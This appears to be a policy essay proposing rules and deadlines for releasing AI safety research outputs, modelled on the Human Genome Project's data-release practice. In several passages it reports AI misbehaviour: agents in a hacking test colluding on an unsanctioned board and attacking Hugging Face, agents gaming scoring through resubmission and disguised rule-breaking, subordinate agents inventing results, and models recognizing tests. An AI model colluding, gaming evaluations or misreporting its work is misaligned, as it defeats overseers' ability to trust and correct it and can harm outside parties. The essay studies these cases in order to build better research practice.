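Hugging Face told the public about the attack within three days, before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were the likely attackers. Hugging Face's users could start taking precautions without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI and two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, gave the fuller account six weeks later, all on the same day.

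METR's report gave researchers much more detail. It described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test of their hacking skills but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Other laboratories that run many agents at once could use these details to check their own systems, but they did not have METR's account until 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents.

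Some of that delay was probably unavoidable, since the investigators had tens of thousands of messages to examine. The Frontier Model Forum had warned in May that short reporting deadlines produce unreliable reports if they are set as though the root cause were already known. Maynard Olson had objected to nightly release on similar grounds. Hugging Face's early notice came before the August reports, just as the genome centers released unfinished sequence before finished sequence. However, the notice and the reports came from different organizations, and no shared rule connected them.

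### Does anyone set a deadline?

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. Developers of the most advanced models have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also publish a report on a new frontier model by the day they deploy it. The promises Google made in 2024 lacked this kind of release trigger. But SB 53's deployment report covers only a summary of the tests on a finished product, and a safety team can work for months on datasets and tools that never appear in such a summary.

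ARIA's Safeguarded AI program came closer to setting deadlines for research outputs. Its June 2025 plan called for the theory team to hand over a full specification of its mathematical language in September 2026, so that the software teams could build it by the following autumn. Each date applied to one large deliverable that another team needed, so an unplanned dataset or finding would have had no deadline. The plan covered delivery within the program, not to the public.

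No arrangement described here obliges researchers to release a routine dataset, tool or finding to the public within a fixed time of producing it. The nearest thing to a fixed interval for research papers is a delay reported at Google DeepMind, where scientists described having to wait at least six months before they could publish. In 1992, by contrast, the NIH gave its laboratories at most six months to release their data.

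## Which safety outputs could be released quickly

The HGP's daily deadline depended on conditions that AI safety research only partly shares. Every sequencing center produced the same kind of data, a computer could check whether the data had met the release trigger, and public databases were ready to accept it. Maxson Jones and colleagues note that by the early 1990s biologists had several accepted ways of sharing data before publication. A few large centers did most of the sequencing, two funders paid for most of it, and the sequence could do very little harm.

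The number of producers and funders depends more on the program than on the kind of output. Several organizations with the same funders could meet both conditions, even though the whole AI safety field does not. But it may be hard to keep the number of producers small. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, estimate that an AI agent working as a safety researcher costs about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Sequencing a large share of the genome took a building full of machines, so the HGP's funders knew every major producer. A safety program could bind its own grantees to a release rule, but much similar work may soon come from people it does not fund.

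The other four conditions vary by output. The table applies them to the six outputs of the imaginary investigation into coding agents that falsely claim to have passed tests, with DNA sequence for comparison.

| Output | Uniform unit? | Trigger a computer could check | Existing public home | Harm from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence | Yes, the letter | A contig passes 1 or 2 kb | GenBank and its partners | Very little |
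| Labelled agent logs | Partly: one log, one label | Every log in a batch has a label | Dataset-hosting sites | Low for invented tasks, higher for real users' logs |
| Evaluation tool | No | A new version passes its automated tests | Public code repositories | Usually low |
| Held-out test set | Yes, the question | A replacement set comes into use | None while it is private | Loss of its value as a test |
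| Deliberately flawed model | Partly: one trained model | The training run ends | Model-hosting sites | Depends on the flaw |
| Vulnerability report | No | A set time passes after the team tells the developer | None | High until the developer repairs the flaw |
| Research finding | No | None, unless the finding is a test score | Preprint sites and blogs | Mostly the cost of being wrong |

The labelled logs and the evaluation tool are the outputs most like DNA sequence data. The tool has no natural unit, but programmers run automated tests on each new version of their software, and these tests provide a better trigger for release than the logs have. Laboratories already release tools like this without a rule requiring it. Anthropic published the software behind the study by Chen and colleagues so that others could build on it and use it on their own models. For the remaining outputs, a release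 rule has to address at least one problem that genome sequencing projects hardly faced.

### Test sets: exposure and hidden errors

DNA sequence remained just as useful after a center posted it, but a held-out test set may become less useful once it is released, because a developer can train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how this happened to one of the best-known tests of programming ability. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each based on a fixed bug from one of 12 public software projects. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some problems. In one case, Google's model reproduced the fix, including the line numbers,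 when given only the problem's catalogue name. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, because they had learned requirements missing from the written description.

Publishing the test was only part of the cause. The bugs and their fixes were public before anyone collected them, so models could have learned them even if the test had stayed private. The imaginary team's two hundred private jobs are safer if the engineers wrote them from scratch.

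Keeping test questions secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, keeps nearly all of its FrontierMath problems private. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 percent. OpenAI, which had paid for the test's development, could also study some questions that its competitors could not.

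Errors can last in public benchmarks as well as secret ones, as they did in SWE-bench Verified. Three experts had reviewed each problem before the benchmark came out in August 2024. Eighteen months later, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed to solve, with at least six engineers examining each one. At least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems, had serious flaws. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem didn't mention, and others checked for features it didn't describe. The flawed problems make up at least 16 percent of the full set. The error rate among the other 362 problems is probably lower, because OpenAI selected problems that o3 often failed.

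In both cases, only a deliberate and expensive review showed how bad the problem was. A program could therefore keep its test questions private and still have outsiders check them, much as the sequencing centers checked one another's raw data. The reviewers should not work for a company that might train on the questions. The program could also publish a small sample to show everyone else what kind of questions the test contains, as Epoch AI does with twelve of its problems. Once a new set replaces the old one, the program can publish the old questions in full so anyone can check past results against them.

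This means paying people to write new questions regularly, but without its private jobs the imaginary team would have thought it had stopped its agent from making false claims. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues' AI agents tried to improve a model's score on a single safety test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

### Results that AI agents produce in bulk

Maynard Olson thought a day was too little time for a supervisor to check new data, and AI agents can now produce results faster than any supervisor can read them.

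Chen and colleagues assigned teams of five agents, all Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to fix ten common faults in small AI models, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks. An agent would propose a training method, train a model for about half an hour and receive a score. The agents produced 1,601 methods across all runs. One person would need about 40 working weeks to check them at one hour each.

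The researchers therefore automated most of the checking. Each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before it saw any results, and the system froze the text so that the agent could not change it afterwards. One AI monitor looked for banned shortcuts in the code, and another checked that the code matched the paper. A later review of the agents' logs found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in case random variation gave it a better score. In other cases, agents had copied a test's format in their training data or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best came from cheating.

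Results like these would suit nightly release well. Each consists of a frozen description, a copy of the code and a score, and a computer can detect when the score arrives. The best method for each fault had the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so its score is probably too high, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Releasing all 150 would also let readers allow for this bias, which they can't do from the winning score alone.

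Sharing results quickly also seemed to help the agents. In one comparison, agents that could read one another's results closed 23.3 percent of the gap between a model's original safety scores and perfect ones, compared with 17.1 percent for agents that could not. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

The monitors that ran the automated checks used the same model as the agents, so they might share the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

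Research without a numerical measure of success is much harder to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and $3,000 in model fees for each question. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

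One of the agents was looking for a signal that would show when the data given to a model no longer resembles the data it was built for. After several of its ideas failed, it concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same question for months, called this "a huge leap". A mistake like this could harm safety research, because other laboratories, most of them without Nguyen's experience of the problem, might abandon a promising approach after reading that it doesn't work.

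The agents' own reviewing software found many of the same faults and never recommended accepting either paper. But it mostly rated them just short of acceptance, and the agents responded by adding qualifications instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues also found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misreported results. The agent in charge caught all five, but only because it was instructed to double-check.

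This small study covers two papers. The reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work, and some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same faults. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that automated safety research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving a developer wrongly confident that its next model is safe. Their argument is hypothetical, but the conclusion Nguyen rejected is a small example of the kind of error they describe.

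Olson's objection is therefore weaker than it was in 1996 for results with a trustworthy score, but stronger for open-ended conclusions. A good set of safety tests can score how reliable a training method is, much as *phred* did for unfinished sequence, but no program can do this for a conclusion.

Waiting for a journal or conference to approve the work would not solve the problem. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and repeating the process would have rejected about half of those accepted. A short delay for a second team to try to reproduce the result would probably catch more errors than a long wait for ordinary reviewers.

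A second team can also find where a result stops holding. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's guidance. On small models, their best method closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong one could achieve. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production equipment, it found no statistically significant improvement. The small-model result was still worth releasing, provided the researchers stated what they had tested. Anthropic also concluded that the bottleneck in safety research might move from producing ideas to evaluating them. If it does, a program that releases more results will need to spend more on checking them.

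### Misuse and capability gains

A safety output can be correct and still be dangerous to publish. Thurnherr (2025) points out in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that evaluators often have to draw out a model's dangerous abilities to measure them, and that a criminal could use the same techniques. Criminals or rival governments can also learn from test results which lines of attack look promising.

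The risk has grown as models have become more capable. Models now outperform PhD-level experts on some tests of abilities that could be misused for biological or chemical harm, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Users can consistently get around the safeguards on these models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A company can fix a model on its own servers but cannot recall downloaded copies, so a technique for defeating safeguards might keep working on those copies indefinitely.

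Safety research can also speed up AI development, because a safer model is usually a more reliable product. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 created about 2,400 training examples for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The early version then scored 65 percent in an audit for the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. Two published training pipelines for other models used more than a hundred times as many examples. Any company that copied the method might save money and launch its next model sooner.

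One reason for release is that many developers do not use existing safety methods. Casper and Mindermann write that these methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They compare AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on safety information, and argue that competitors would lose little by sharing much of their safety research.

Anthropic, for example, recently added new tests after cybersecurity incidents involving some of its models. Its tests before release had not revealed how badly those models could behave. One new test is a faulty hacking exercise that a model cannot complete without going outside the permitted targets. Another developer could build a similar test from that one-sentence description, but a criminal would learn nothing useful from it. If Anthropic had kept the idea to itself, other companies might have learned it only from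 their own incidents.

Neither side has measured the effects of publication. A rise in misuse doesn't show that published safety research contributed to it, and an incident that existing methods could have prevented doesn't show that the developer would have adopted them if they had been easier to find. The decision to release a particular output has to rest on comparing what new abilities it would give an attacker with how many defenders need it. By that standard, an evaluation tool for false claims should be released immediately, but instructions for drawing out a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses should not. Most methods that make models more honest should also be released immediately, because they benefit a competitor's users directly, while the harm from helping the competitor is indirect.

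Whether to release a deliberately flawed model quickly depends on the flaw. A small model that lies about whether its software passed a test is useful to people building lie detectors and of little use to anyone else. But if a team released a model trained to plant security holes in software without being noticed, other people could use it for that purpose, and the team could not take it back.

The developer affected by a vulnerability should get the full details first, because it can repair the flaw. Other developers may have the same flaw and could receive the details under an agreement like the Frontier Model Forum's. The public can have a general description once the flaw is repaired. Keeping the details secret protects users for less time than it used to. Casper and Mindermann report that new AI models have increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software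 by more than 1,000 percent, and an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaw independently. A developer should therefore not have unlimited time to repair it. If the flaw affects open-weight models that nobody can repair, the working details may have to stay restricted after the general description is public.

### Companies' secrets and users' conversations

Some safety research is possible only because a company gives outsiders access to a model it has not released. The company will expect them to keep its secrets, and Thurnherr warns that a government institute that shares too freely may lose access it has no legal power to demand. As a rough test, she suggests that governments share information with each other by default if it is clearly not proprietary and a leak clearly could not help someone misuse AI or build more capable systems. She includes evaluation software such as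 Inspect in this category. Governments should decide case by case whether to share detailed evaluation methods, and should normally keep results on unreleased models private.

Her test concerns a small network of governments, so a rule for publishing to everyone would have to be stricter. The test also makes it hard to publish results from unreleased models, which are often the results users need most. The reason for secrecy becomes much weaker once the company launches the model, so a program could require the results to be published that day. Researchers would have to agree on this with the company before they get access, because they have little bargaining power afterwards.

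A simpler solution is to avoid confidential models where possible. Anthropic uses open-weight models for all projects in its fellowship program for outside researchers, including the experiment on training a strong model under a weaker one's guidance, and it could publish the code and data. Chen and colleagues also used open-weight models for most of their work. For their experiment on the unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8, they published the scores and the approximate number of training examples.

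Partial release can also protect other researchers. Kirgis and colleagues released the agent's paper and detailed logs for one of their two experiments but withheld both for the other, because the human researchers' paper on the same question was not yet public. This is an ordinary publication embargo, and it should end when that paper appears.

Logs of people using AI raise the same privacy problem as medical genetics. A coding agent's log may contain an employer's private software, a customer's address or a password. A person who asks a chatbot about an illness has not agreed to appear in a public research archive. Deleting names would not be enough, because a few details about a person's job and town can identify them, just as a genotype could identify a patient in a pooled table.

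Logs from invented tasks avoid most of this, since no real user is involved, but they still need checking before release. In one experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in its project files. A script that posted the files every night would have published it. The sequencing centers checked their contigs for stray DNA before posting them, and a safety program could similarly scan its files for passwords. Software is good at finding passwords in a standard format but much worse at recognizing private details, such as a description of someone's divorce. Real users' logs should therefore stay under controlled access, even though invented tasks may miss some of what people actually do with AI.

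### Safety material in training data

Anything a program publishes may also become training data for later models. Sometimes this is intended, as with the labelled logs, which developers could use to teach agents to report failures honestly. But test questions no longer work as a test once models have trained on them.

Published tests may also teach models what a test looks like. Casper and Mindermann report that some models have begun to show signs of recognizing when researchers are evaluating them. A model that can do this might behave well only during tests. Chen and colleagues considered this risk serious enough to reject any training method that made their larger models more likely to recognize a test. Their agents also needed little information to imitate a test's format. They never saw the questions in the safety tests, but in ten cases they built training data in a test's format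 from prior knowledge of that test.

OpenAI recommends putting test files behind a password and marking them with a canary string, a unique run of characters that developers can search for when they remove files from their training data. The mark works only if developers look for it, and it is lost when somebody describes the test in a blog post. A program can reduce the amount of test material that ends up in training data by marking material meant for testing but not material meant for training. It could prevent this entirely only by not publishing, which would harm other researchers far more than it would help protect the tests.

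### Fast, delayed, restricted or withheld

The outputs fall into four groups based on these considerations. "Restricted" outputs are available only through controlled access, and "withheld" outputs stay with whoever produced or supplied them.

| Release | Outputs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Evaluation tools; labelled logs from invented tasks; scored results, including failures; flawed models that are harmless outside a laboratory | Automated checks can do most of the work, many people can use the output, and it gives attackers little |
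| Delayed | Open-ended findings | A second team needs time to try to reproduce them |
| Delayed | Results on unreleased models; general descriptions of vulnerabilities; old test sets | The main reason for secrecy ends with the model's launch, the repair or the replacement of the test |
| Restricted | Test sets in use; working details of vulnerabilities; techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities; real users' logs | Reviewers, developers or researchers need them, but publication would spoil the test, help attackers or expose users |
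| Withheld | Passwords; companies' model files and trade secrets; instructions that would substantially help someone build a weapon | Other researchers seldom need them, or a single leak could do too much harm |

In the imaginary investigation, the team would publish four of its six outputs fairly soon. It could release the logs, the tool and the small lying model as soon as they passed their checks, and the finding once another team had tried to reproduce it. The private jobs and the password sentence would go only to people who needed them, although the public would eventually get the old jobs and a general account of the flaw.

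Open-ended findings are the hardest to schedule for release, because a team that expects criticism can always say it needs more time to check, as the genome centers could with finished sequence. The delay therefore needs a fixed limit, after which the team releases the finding labeled as unconfirmed. Some of the released conclusions would be wrong, but other laboratories would know about them and could test them.

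## A worked release rule for a program of five organizations

Suppose five organizations run an AI safety program together. Two funders pay 90 percent of the cost, and a company that develops AI models pays the rest. Each month the organizations produce 200 outputs, or 40 per organization: 150 code changes and run logs (the records a computer keeps of each experiment), 30 datasets, 15 vulnerability reports and five held-out test sets. These figures are invented for illustration.

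### The draft

The two funders could put a rule like this in every grant:

1. Coverage. Members follow this rule for all work that the program pays for, in whole or in part, including work with outside partners.
2. Register. Members enter each output in a public register, run by the funders, on the day they produce it. If the output is not yet public, the entry gives its type and a hash.
3. Equal access. Members release each output to everyone at the same time. Only the people who check it, and developers who must repair a flaw it describes, may see it earlier.
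4. Delays. Only the person named in the table below may grant a delay. The register shows the reason and the end date. Nobody may renew a delay.
5. Restriction. The release officer may limit an output to approved users if publication would expose someone's private life or substantially help an attacker. The restriction lapses after a year unless the officer renews it in writing.
6. Scorecard. The funders publish each member's record every month and consider it when they decide on the next grant.
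7. Use. Anyone may use a released output, and publish work based on it, at any time.
8. Credit. Users credit the people who made the output.

The release officer works for the two funders and not for any member.

| Output | Trigger | Public deadline | Repository | Check before release | Who may grant a delay, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes and run logs | The code passes its automated tests, or the run ends | 24 hours | Public code repository and log archive | Software scans for passwords, private details and dangerous content; a person reads whatever it flags | Reviewer on duty, five working days |
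| Datasets | Every item in the batch has a label | 30 days | Dataset-hosting site | Another member relabels a sample and looks for private details | Release officer, 30 days |
| Vulnerability reports | A second person reproduces the flaw | Developer told the same day; public told after a fix or 90 days, whichever comes first | The program's register | A reviewer removes working details from the public description | Release officer, 14 days, if the developer has set a date for the fix |
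| Held-out test sets | A replacement comes into use, or the set is a year old | The same day | Dataset-hosting site | Another member checks the questions in confidence before their first use | Release officer, 90 days, to finish a comparison already under way |

The coverage clause prevents a member from avoiding the deadlines by taking on an outside partner. It follows HUGO's *Summary of Principles Agreed at the First International Strategy Meeting*, which also records the 1997 meeting's decision to apply the same release principles to collaborations with outside biologists.

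A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from it, but any change to the file produces a different hash. A member can therefore use a dated hash to prove later that a secret test set existed in its present form on that day. Before publishing the details of software flaws that its Claude models have found, Anthropic publishes hashes for them. The dates beside the hashes come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash was first listed. Under the draft, the funders' register would date each entry, so a member could not backdate one.

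The 24-hour deadline for logs leaves little time to pick out the flattering runs. If a reviewer has not decided on a flagged item after five working days, the item stays private, because automatic release might publish a password. The register lists the item as late, but the delay counts against the reviewers, not the member.

The draft rule does not cover written findings or deliberately flawed models, so the release officer would have to agree on a release date for each with the team at the start.

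### Why 90 days?

The 90-day limit is a convention from software security. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the company responsible 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. According to the team's policy page (Google Project Zero 2019, last updated July 2025), its researchers had previously spent more than a decade letting software companies choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

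Google's Project Zero counts 1,927 flaws handled since February 2015, when it began to allow extensions. Companies fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day extension, which Project Zero grants only if the company commits to a fix in that time. Project Zero published the remaining 60, or 3 percent, without a fix. These are Google's own figures, and there is no comparison group of flaws reported without a deadline. Project Zero also acknowledges that some companies fix the flaws it reports before those reported by others, so a little-known safety program should expect slower fixes.

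Other organizations use different limits. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, publishes after 45 days under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The security company VulnCheck allows 120 days and no extensions under its own *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. In *the 90 day disclosure policy is dead*, a post carried by OODA Loop, a security researcher argues that AI now finds and exploits flaws so fast that companies should repair every critical one immediately. That speed is a good reason to tell the developer the same day, and to shorten the limit to seven days once attackers are using a flaw, as Google, Anthropic and VulnCheck do. It is a weaker reason to shorten the limit for every flaw, because faster attacks don't reduce the time a developer needs to retrain a model, which may be two months.

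The draft is more cautious than Project Zero, which publishes technical details at the deadline even if no fix exists. Project Zero argues that this helps attackers very little, because its reports usually describe one part of an attack and the rest takes skill and money. But anyone could use the password sentence from the imaginary investigation by pasting it into a file. On day 90 the program would therefore publish only a general description of an unrepaired flaw. It would publish the working details 30 days after a fix, an interval that Project Zero introduced in 2021 to give users time to install the repair (Willis, 2021). The drawback is that a general description puts less pressure on the developer than full details would.

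Keeping these two dates separate also avoids a confusion in Anthropic's policy for flaws that its models find in other people's software. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* promises details after 90 days or a patch, whichever comes first, but also says the company will generally wait 45 days after a patch. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* pointed out the conflict and counted ten findings still unpublished after 90 days. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check the policy's wording.

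The register would publish a notice of each vulnerability report within a week, naming the developer, the product and the deadline. Project Zero began a trial of such notices in July 2025. They alert companies whose products contain another company's software (Willis, 2025). They could also alert businesses that build their products on someone else's AI model.

One flaw may affect several developers' models. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that their forms had from 7 to 53 fields. They built a form that turns one submission into a standard report for several developers, and the program could use it. Project Zero doesn't share its reports with third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower repairs. A reasonable compromise is to send the working details only to developers whose models the team has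 tested and found vulnerable.

A developer's terms may conflict with the rule. Under its bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, Anthropic asks researchers not to disclose even the existence of a flaw until they have its written permission. A member that accepted these terms could not make the register entry or publish on day 90. VulnCheck refuses to join programs that prohibit disclosure. The members could do the same and forgo the rewards, or the funders could negotiate an exception with the main developers before the program starts.

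### The review load

If the scan flags 10 percent of the 150 code changes and logs, a person has to read 15 of them. People also check all 30 datasets, 15 vulnerability reports and five test sets, which makes 65 items a month. At two hours each, that is 130 hours, or nearly one full-time job. If the work is split evenly, each of the five members checks 13 items a month, which takes 26 hours.

| Assumption | Items for a person | Hours a month |
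|---|---|---|
| The draft as written | 65 | 130 |
| The scan flags 30 percent | 95 | 190 |
| Each vulnerability report takes ten hours | 65 | 250 |
| AI agents produce ten times as many code changes and logs | 200 | 400 |

Two hours is probably too little for a vulnerability report. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce the software flaws that its models report. By November 2, 2026, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in a year, and the firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, or 17 percent. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". It sent 3,225 findings to software maintainers without this review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for that. The maintainers are also short of time. Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported.

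The scan will also miss some secrets. If three of the 150 fast items contain a secret and the scan catches nine out of ten, one will get out about every three months. The members should be ready to cancel an exposed password within minutes, since they can't rely on deleting the file.

### The public scorecard

Each output counts in the month of its public deadline. In this invented month, member A released 38 of the 40 outputs due on time, so it scores 95 percent.

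| Member | Code and logs | Datasets | Vulnerability reports | Test sets | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 30 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 38 of 40 | 95% |
| B | 30 of 30 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| C | 28 of 30 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 36 of 40 | 90% |
| D | 30 of 30 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 38 of 40 | 95% |
| E | 20 of 30 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 40 | 60% |

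Members A and D have the same score, but A was late with two of its three vulnerability reports, which matters much more than two late datasets. A member could also raise its score by splitting one code change into five. The genome centers could not do this, because they counted letters of DNA. The funders should therefore publish the columns for each type of output and give little weight to the total.

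A score of 95 percent would be unusually good. Aligning Science Across Parkinson's, a global research initiative, requires its grantees to share datasets, code, protocols and important laboratory materials by the time they publish, according to its *Investing in Open Science* (2025). Each funded team must hire a project manager, who also handles the initiative's compliance checks, according to preLights' *From policy to practice*. Even so, the teams openly share only 60 to 84 percent of these outputs, depending on the type, according to Thibault's *Open Science Compliance Review*. Thibault works with the initiative, and his figures measure whether teams shared an output at all.

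A deadline can achieve little by itself, as clinical trials show. American law requires the sponsors of certain trials to report results within a year. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020) that sponsors had met the deadline for 1,722 of 4,209 trials, or 41 percent. The regulator can fine a sponsor up to $11,569 a day, according to the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, but DeVito and his coauthors blame the poor compliance on a lack of enforcement.

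They suggested a public audit of each sponsor as a stopgap. Their group had already put such a tracker online in 2018, but compliance did not improve between July 2018 and September 2019. Compliance might have been worse without the tracker. Even so, the safety program's funders should not expect a tracker to work unless they are prepared to act on its results.

### The credit clause

The full clause would read:

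> Each release carries a permanent identifier and names the people who designed, built, ran, labelled and checked it, with their roles. Anyone who publishes work that relies on the release cites its identifier. Member organizations count releases and their citations in hiring and promotion decisions.

The first sentence gives technicians and engineers something to put on a résumé, which the Fort Lauderdale agreement did not do. The third sentence binds only the five member organizations, so it may not help an engineer who applies for a job elsewhere.

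The second sentence has to bind people who have no grant from the program. Members can do this with a license that lets anyone reuse a dataset if they credit its makers. Aligning Science Across Parkinson's allows no license more restrictive than this, according to Sherpa's *Aligning Science Across Parkinson's*. But a license only covers copying, so it can't require credit from someone who takes an idea from a run log.

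### A member that is always late

Member E has scored about 60 percent for six months. Under the scorecard clause, the funders publish this score and may give E less money next time. Aligning Science Across Parkinson's also considers compliance when it awards further grants, according to its slides.

The draft fails if the next grant is two years away, because at 16 late outputs a month, E would have released 384 late by then. The scorecard also doesn't record why outputs are late. In the clinical trials study, sponsors with many trials were far more likely to meet the deadline than those with few, perhaps because they had staff who knew the procedure. If E lacks an engineer to run its release software, a smaller grant will make the problem worse.

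Under a revised clause, the funders could lend E an engineer if it stayed below 80 percent for three months. If E was still below 80 percent three months later, they would hold back a tenth of each monthly payment until E had released its overdue items. The loan would cost the program an engineer's salary, and the smaller payments might leave E short of money for research.

The funders could instead move E down the queue for shared computers. Britain's Human Genome Mapping Program did something similar in the early 1990s. In its 1992 report, quoted by Maxson Jones and colleagues, the program warned that laboratories that did not share would "find themselves waiting for service". Like the HGP's claims cap, moving E down the queue would limit a late member's new work, but it would slow safety research to speed up release. Holding back money is the better choice, provided E gets help first.

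### A company that wants three months' first access

The company that pays the remaining 10 percent asks to see every dataset three months before the public, which the equal-access clause forbids. In a letter released by the National Institutes of Health, the HGP's American funders opposed a similar arrangement for German industry, partly because it could lead to calls for the same protection elsewhere. If the program gives one company early access, it will find it hard to refuse others.

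If the program refuses, the company might withdraw its money. If output fell in proportion, the program would lose 20 outputs a month, three of them datasets. If the program agreed to the company's terms, all 30 datasets produced each month would reach everyone else three months late, and 90 would be waiting at any time. Refusing is the better choice on these figures. A company can support this kind of work without early access: Google pays for Project Zero but normally does not see the team's reports on other companies' software before the public does.

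The draft works less well if the company contributes an unreleased model for the members to test. The company has a legitimate reason to check the results for trade secrets before publication, but the clause makes no exception for this. The members could give the company ten working days to mark confidential details and then publish on the day it launches the model. But the company would control that date and might never launch a model that did badly in the tests. A six-month limit would prevent it from withholding the results indefinitely, but some companies would then refuse to let the members test their models.

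### An outside team that publishes first

A university group downloads a dataset on the day a member releases it and posts a paper two weeks later, before the member has finished its own. The use clause allows this, and the group has done nothing wrong if it cited the dataset. If it did not, the member can ask for a correction, but the funders cannot withhold a grant because the group has none from them.

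The draft protects the program's readers better than it protects its junior staff. An engineer who spent six months labelling the logs may have lost her most important paper, and a marker paper would not have prevented that.

The members could add a six-month embargo on one named analysis of each dataset. If every team asked for one, 180 analyses would be off limits at any given time, even to the other four members. That would delay some of the research the release rule is meant to speed up.

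The program would do better to help the engineer publish first. A team already has 30 days between completing a dataset and releasing it, and the program could pay for two weeks of that time to write a short report. Doing this for all 30 datasets would take 60 weeks of work a month, or about 14 full-time people. Doing it for only the three most important would take six weeks a month, or between one and two people, but the engineers behind the other 27 would still risk somebody else publishing first.
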